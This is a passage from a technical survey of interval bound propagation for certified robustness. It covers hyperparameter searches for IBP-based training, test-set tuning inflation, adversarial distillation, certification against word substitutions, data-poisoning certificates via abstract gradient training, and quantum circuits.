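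At 2/255, the lowest κ gives the highest certified accuracy, the same value the grid search reached with κ at 0. Dropping the transition therefore did not reduce IBP's certified accuracy at this radius, but it did reduce clean accuracy. Keeping κ near 0.9 lowered certified accuracy by 1.7 points and raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points, a trade-off outside the range of a grid ending at 0.3.

The last row combines a large κ with a training radius almost 50% above the test radius. The large radius makes the network easier to certify, and the clean loss limits the drop in clean accuracy. The grid search did not cover this combination because it fixed the training radius at the test radius for this benchmark. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had used a final κ of 1/2 with a training radius only 10% above the test radius.

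For CROWN-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the κ transition is crucial and that researchers should not have abandoned it. The CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 ended with κ between 0.63 and 0.96. The evidence for lowering κ during training is weaker than the evidence for including the clean loss, because the study did not compare a falling κ with a constant κ of the same final value. Zhang and colleagues had found that the final value of κ matters much more than the starting value.

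### Other settings

The best end value of β depended on the radius. At 2/255, it was between 0.87 and 1 in the three CROWN-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, so these networks used the tighter bound almost throughout training. At 8/255, it was between 0 and 0.06, so training moved almost entirely to the interval bound. Starting from random settings, the search led to the same choice that Zhang and colleagues had made by hand in 2019. On TinyImageNet, the end values were between 0.63 and 0.75.

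The search also found that no single schedule suited every benchmark. Earlier studies had used at most one epoch of warm-up, but the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 had four or five. For SABR, the listed ramp-ups at 2/255 took 104 to 108 of the 160 epochs, while those on TinyImageNet took only 25 to 44, compared with the 80 that Mao and colleagues had used there.

Reducing the weight on the ramp-up penalties gave CROWN-IBP strictly better trade-offs on TinyImageNet. One of its networks at 2/255 used no penalties, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the penalties made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP. The IBP networks on CIFAR-10 used penalty weights of 0.13 to 0.74.

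SABR and MTL-IBP depended most on the settings that control how much interval training they contain. For SABR, this setting is the width of its box as a fraction of the full box, and for MTL-IBP it is α. On TinyImageNet, the listed networks used fractions of 0.001 to 0.002 for SABR and an α of 0.001 for MTL-IBP, so the interval bound had a tiny weight in the loss. At 8/255, the values were between 0.2 and 0.5.

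Several of these values are at the edge of the search range, which was 0.001 to 0.5 for both settings. Mao and colleagues had found that SABR worked best with a fraction of 0.7 at 8/255 and 0.8 on MNIST at 0.3. The joint search could not try either value, although it was meant to include every value used in earlier work. This may be why its best SABR network at 8/255 certified 34.96% of images, slightly fewer than the grid search's 35.34%.

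The importance scores have a similar limit, because a setting looks more important if the search varies it widely, and κ varied over the full range from 0 to 1. The scores identify which settings are worth tuning but not their best values, which depend on each other. At 2/255, the joint search for MTL-IBP beat a simpler one that tried 20 values of α and kept the published values for everything else, but the two did about equally well at 8/255.

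### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training have commonly chosen their settings using test accuracy, even though a test set should measure performance on images that played no part in building the network. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic, but they followed it in their main study to keep the results comparable.

With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point. Training adds its own randomness. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to half a point, and some networks fell behind others on both measures. A search that trains 300 networks and keeps the best will therefore keep some that were lucky. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds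 0.5 points.

To measure the inflation, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing the settings on a held-out 20% of the training images and evaluating the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, the new front was worse than the original for every method, and at 8/255 it was worse almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods generalise.

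If the validation runs trained only on the remaining 80% of the images, some of the loss comes from having less data, so the gap is an upper estimate of the inflation. The ranking of the four methods should be less affected than the absolute figures, because each had the same number of trials on the same test images. Comparisons with older results are less reliable, since a method with more trials has had more chances to score well by luck.

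### Adversarial distillation

Neither study includes a method that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026 and call AD-CERT. It begins with a teacher, a network trained on PGD attacks, which is accurate and resists attacks but which a complete verifier cannot certify in reasonable time. A second network of the same design, the student, then learns from the teacher's predictions and from interval bounds at once:

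$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

P stands for the probabilities a network assigns to the classes, and x_adv is an attacked version of the image x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The student has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

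Apart from a constant, the first term is the usual adversarial loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the network's margins grow, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the best margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, though they do not test that explanation separately.

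The table compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, an earlier method in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features, and with the joint-search network with the highest listed certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Test set and radius | AD-CERT | CC-DIST | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85%, 93.98% | none given | 98.52%, 94.00% (IBP) |
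| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21%, 65.08% | 81.55%, 64.60% | 79.10%, 64.61% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69%, 35.84% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 51.87%, 35.74% (MTL-IBP) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06%, 28.19% | 43.78%, 27.88% | 39.75%, 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on every benchmark, but they took most of the figures for the other methods from the grid search. Compared with the joint search results, AD-CERT's lead falls to 0.47 points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255, and plain IBP matches it on MNIST. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, at almost the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT has not been tuned with a joint search, so its results might improve too.

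Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST using the same teacher, code and verifier. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the test images at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. However, both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST had reached 64.60% with its own settings. The 5.4-point gap therefore reflects the settings as well as the method, and the researchers acknowledge that further tuning could narrow it.

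Interval training no longer gives the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. Melis and colleagues list 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy for SORTNET, a network without ReLUs whose design limits how quickly its outputs can change with the input. Its certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's. At 2/255, SORTNET's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, about the same as that of well-tuned IBP.

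## Interval training for text, weights and other perturbations

The comparisons so far all concern images whose pixels may change slightly. The interval method needs only a box that contains every allowed input and a rule for passing a box through each layer, so researchers have applied it to other perturbations by building a different initial box or adding rules for new kinds of layers.

### A box around substitute words

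A text classifier first converts each word to a list of numbers, its word vector. An attacker who swaps one word for another replaces its whole vector, so a radius ε around the original vector does not describe the attack. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers to withstand swapping any number of words for similar ones, such as "better" for "best". Each word had at most eight substitutes, but the median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, had 10³¹ possible variants.

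For each position i in the text, they take the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and all its substitutes. If S is the set of allowed words at that position and φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for word w, the bounds are

$$l_{ij} = \min_{w \in S} \varphi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S} \varphi(w)_j$$

One box per position covers every combination of swaps, however many there are.

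The bounds first become loose here, because the box can contain many points that belong to no word. Suppose three words have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their box is a square, and a neuron that subtracts one coordinate from the other gets the interval [−2, 2], although its value is 0 for every word.

Jia and colleagues reduce this problem with a learned layer that transforms each word's vector before they compute the box. In the example, a layer that outputs the sum and the difference of the coordinates would give (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and the box around these points is a line segment. When they left the layer out, or applied it only after computing the box, certified accuracy on held-out reviews never exceeded 52.2%, little better than guessing between two classes.

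### Gates and attention

Text networks often multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, multiplies its memory by numbers called gates. An attention layer decides how much weight to give each word by multiplying vectors. The affine rule does not cover these products because it assumes fixed weights. Jia and colleagues instead multiply the ends of the two intervals in all four combinations and keep the lowest and highest results. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the output interval is [−4, 8].

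Attention then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The weight on word c is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds:

$$u_c^{\text{out}} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{l_j}}$$

This is exact for each weight alone, but the box includes weights that don't add up to 1. With two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but IBP gives an interval of about [5.4, 14.6].

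### The text experiments of 2019

Jia and colleagues tested classifiers on two tasks. On IMDB, the classifier labels a review as positive or negative. On SNLI, it predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. They attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and combines altered texts. They also trained classifiers on randomly altered texts, a method called data augmentation.

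| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| | Data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, attention | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| | Data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |

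As with images, IBP training brought certified accuracy close to accuracy under attack. It also lowered clean accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB. That network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The LSTM did worst, and Jia and colleagues suggest this is because bounds loosen along its long chain of computations.

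They kept the gradual ramp-up by shrinking each box towards the original word's vector and letting it grow to full size during training. Training the convolutional network on full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The schedule helped but was not essential here, whereas the 2018 MNIST networks had failed without it. Keeping a fixed balance between the clean loss and the bound-based loss did no harm.

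*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to δ substitutions per text. The boxes of Jia and colleagues would be needlessly large for this attacker, since they allow every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead use a simplex, a shape with one corner for the original sentence x₀ and one for each possible single substitution. If a substitution changes the sentence's vectors by d, its corner is x₀ + δd. A sentence with δ substitutions is the average of the δ corresponding corners, so it lies inside the simplex.

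An affine function on a simplex reaches its minimum and maximum at the corners, so Huang and colleagues pass every corner through the first layer, take the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and use ordinary interval bounds for the later layers. The simplex is still too large, because at a corner one word has moved δ times as far as any real substitution would move it.

They trained shallow convolutional networks on film-review sentences (SST) and news articles (AG News), with synonyms or keyboard typos as the substitutions. Because δ was small, they could also try every allowed variant, up to 1.4 million for one sentence, and so measure the true robust accuracy:

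| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
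| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The first three rows show that testing with an attack can greatly overstate robustness. Adversarial training seemed to protect the network against typos, but the full search broke most of the sentences that had survived the attack. Synonym substitutions produced far fewer variants, and IBP's advantage over adversarial training was only 1.9 points.

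When Huang and colleagues switched to word vectors that place synonyms close together, the interval bound certified many more sentences, even for networks with ordinary training. They lowered κ, the weight of the clean loss, from 1 to 0.25 during training.

### Deeper language models

Both groups used small networks, and Huang and colleagues warned that the bounds would probably loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, a much deeper language model built from attention layers, because the interval bound grew exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of reviews in the IMDB dataset and 90.58% in the YELP dataset. The IMDB figure is only about two percentage points higher than the 2019 convolutional network's, although the test set-ups may differ.

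*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a later certification method that works with any network architecture. It also claims that IBP methods do not apply to character-level models, which is not quite right, since Huang and colleagues used IBP to train such models on typos.

### Intervals on the weights

The multiplication rule for gates and attention also allows intervals on a network's weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses these intervals to certify a training run against data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data.

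Abstract gradient training (AGT) gives a guarantee for a fixed test input that covers every network training could have produced if an attacker had altered up to n training examples. Ordinary certificates instead cover small changes to the test input for one trained network. AGT covers such changes only if the final check also puts a box around the test input.

AGT computes the intervals alongside training:

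1. Start from the known initial weights, whose intervals have zero width.
2. Pass each training example forward through the network with the current weight intervals. If the attacker may alter the example slightly, use a box for the example as well.
3. Pass the intervals backwards through the gradient calculation, to get an interval for every entry of that example's gradient.
4. Combine these into an interval for the batch's average gradient, assuming that the attacker picks the n most damaging examples.
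5. Update the weight intervals with this gradient interval and go on to the next batch.

After the last batch, a test input goes through the network with the final weight intervals. If the lower bound of the predicted class is above the upper bounds of all other classes, no allowed tampering could have changed the prediction.

Step 4 depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can only delete examples, the upper bound for a weight's average gradient comes from dropping the n examples with the smallest gradients. An attacker who can insert arbitrary examples could make the gradient as large as they like, so training must clip every gradient entry to a fixed range. The certificates assume that the attacker cannot change the initial weights, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate.

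### How the weight intervals grow

A model with a single weight w shows where AGT becomes loose. The model predicts wx and is trained with the squared loss (wx − y)². All four training examples have x = 1 and y = 2, the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker may move one label by up to 1. After one step on the full batch, AGT gives the exact range of the weight, [0.35, 0.45]. After the second step, it gives [0.61, 0.83], while the true range is [0.63, 0.81].

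The two ranges differ because a larger weight has a larger gradient, which pulls it back down. Interval subtraction ignores this dependence and combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient. Each step therefore multiplies the width of AGT's interval by 1.2 and the true width by 0.8, then adds 0.1 to both. After 20 steps, AGT's interval is 18.7 wide and the true one is 0.49 wide.

AGT's bounds are also loose when there are many weights, because it picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs, and that the bounds were weaker for classification with many classes than for regression or binary classification.

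AGT does not use an ε schedule because it minimises an ordinary loss and uses intervals only to bound the parameters that training could have reached. Unlike IBP training, it therefore does not optimise the network for tight bounds.

### Results on poisoned data

On a toy problem with 128 points and ten weights, where the attacker could flip one label, the final intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact mixed-integer program for the whole training run reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

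Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on MNIST with flipped labels, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. They compared it with an existing defence that splits the training data among 3,000 networks and combines their predictions by vote. The voting defence certified more images in every test, but took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds.

AGT did better when most of the network was fixed. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained a small network on retinal scans, then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease it had not seen. Certified accuracy stayed above the pre-trained network's accuracy until about 600 scans in each batch could have wrong labels. Changes to the images were harder to withstand, and perturbations above 0.02 on about 500 scans removed the certified gain.

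The same intervals can certify that a prediction would not change if the network were retrained without the data of up to n people. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a service could then stay online while deletion requests are pending.

### Quantum circuits

*Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026) applies interval bound propagation to classifiers made of quantum gates. A circuit with q qubits has a state described by 2^q numbers called amplitudes. The 2^q pixels of an image set the starting amplitudes, so eight qubits hold a 16 × 16 image. Layers of gates with trainable angles then transform the state, and a measurement gives one score per qubit.

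The first box puts an interval of radius ε around each amplitude. For given angles, a rotation gate is a fixed matrix, so the affine rule applies. The two-qubit gates only swap amplitudes, so they do not widen any interval. The measurement sums the squared amplitudes.

Most of the looseness comes from the rotations. The kind of rotation gate these circuits use can widen intervals by a factor of up to √2, as rotating layers do in the wrapping effect. A layer with one such gate on each of ten qubits can therefore widen them by a factor of up to 2⁵ = 32. Andrews and colleagues also built a version with affine arithmetic, which loses precision only when the measurement squares the amplitudes.

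They trained simulated circuits on MNIST and two similar image sets. The table gives MNIST results for eight layers at ε = 0.001, with a loss that penalises margins below 0.2. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Qubits | Classes | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 97.07%, 94.37% | 97.12%, 96.69% |
| 6 | 6 | 59.01%, 34.22% | 82.47%, 77.76% |
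| 8 | 2 | 99.48%, 69.46% | 99.76%, 99.43% |
| 8 | 8 | 24.59%, 8.03% | 62.19%, 43.78% |
| 10 | 2 | 98.01%, 80.99% | 99.24%, 93.57% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.95%, 1.55% | 10.84%, 1.50% |

Interval arithmetic works for the smallest circuits but quickly becomes less effective as they grow. The eight-qubit, two-class circuit in the interval column kept 99.43% accuracy under a PGD attack, so its low certified accuracy is probably due more to a loose bound than to a fragile classifier.

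On all ten digits, neither version did better than guessing with this loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the affine version reached 20.82% clean and 13.83% certified accuracy, while the interval version still did no better than guessing. The best ten-class circuit on any of the three image sets reached 24% clean accuracy. Andrews and colleagues give no results for the same circuits with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of this failure is due to the bounds.

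The perturbations are also much smaller than the usual MNIST radii of 0.1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.01, a six-qubit affine circuit for four classes classified 87.52% of the images correctly but certified only 4.62%. The paper's formulas apply ε to the amplitudes, whose squares sum to 1. A typical amplitude is about 0.25 with four qubits and 0.03 with ten, so the same ε is a larger relative change in a circuit with more qubits.

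Andrews and colleagues kept the 2018 schedules, training for 5 epochs on the clean loss, 15 while ε grew and κ fell, and 10 at the final values. They trained no circuits without the ramp-up, so it remains unknown whether quantum circuits need it.
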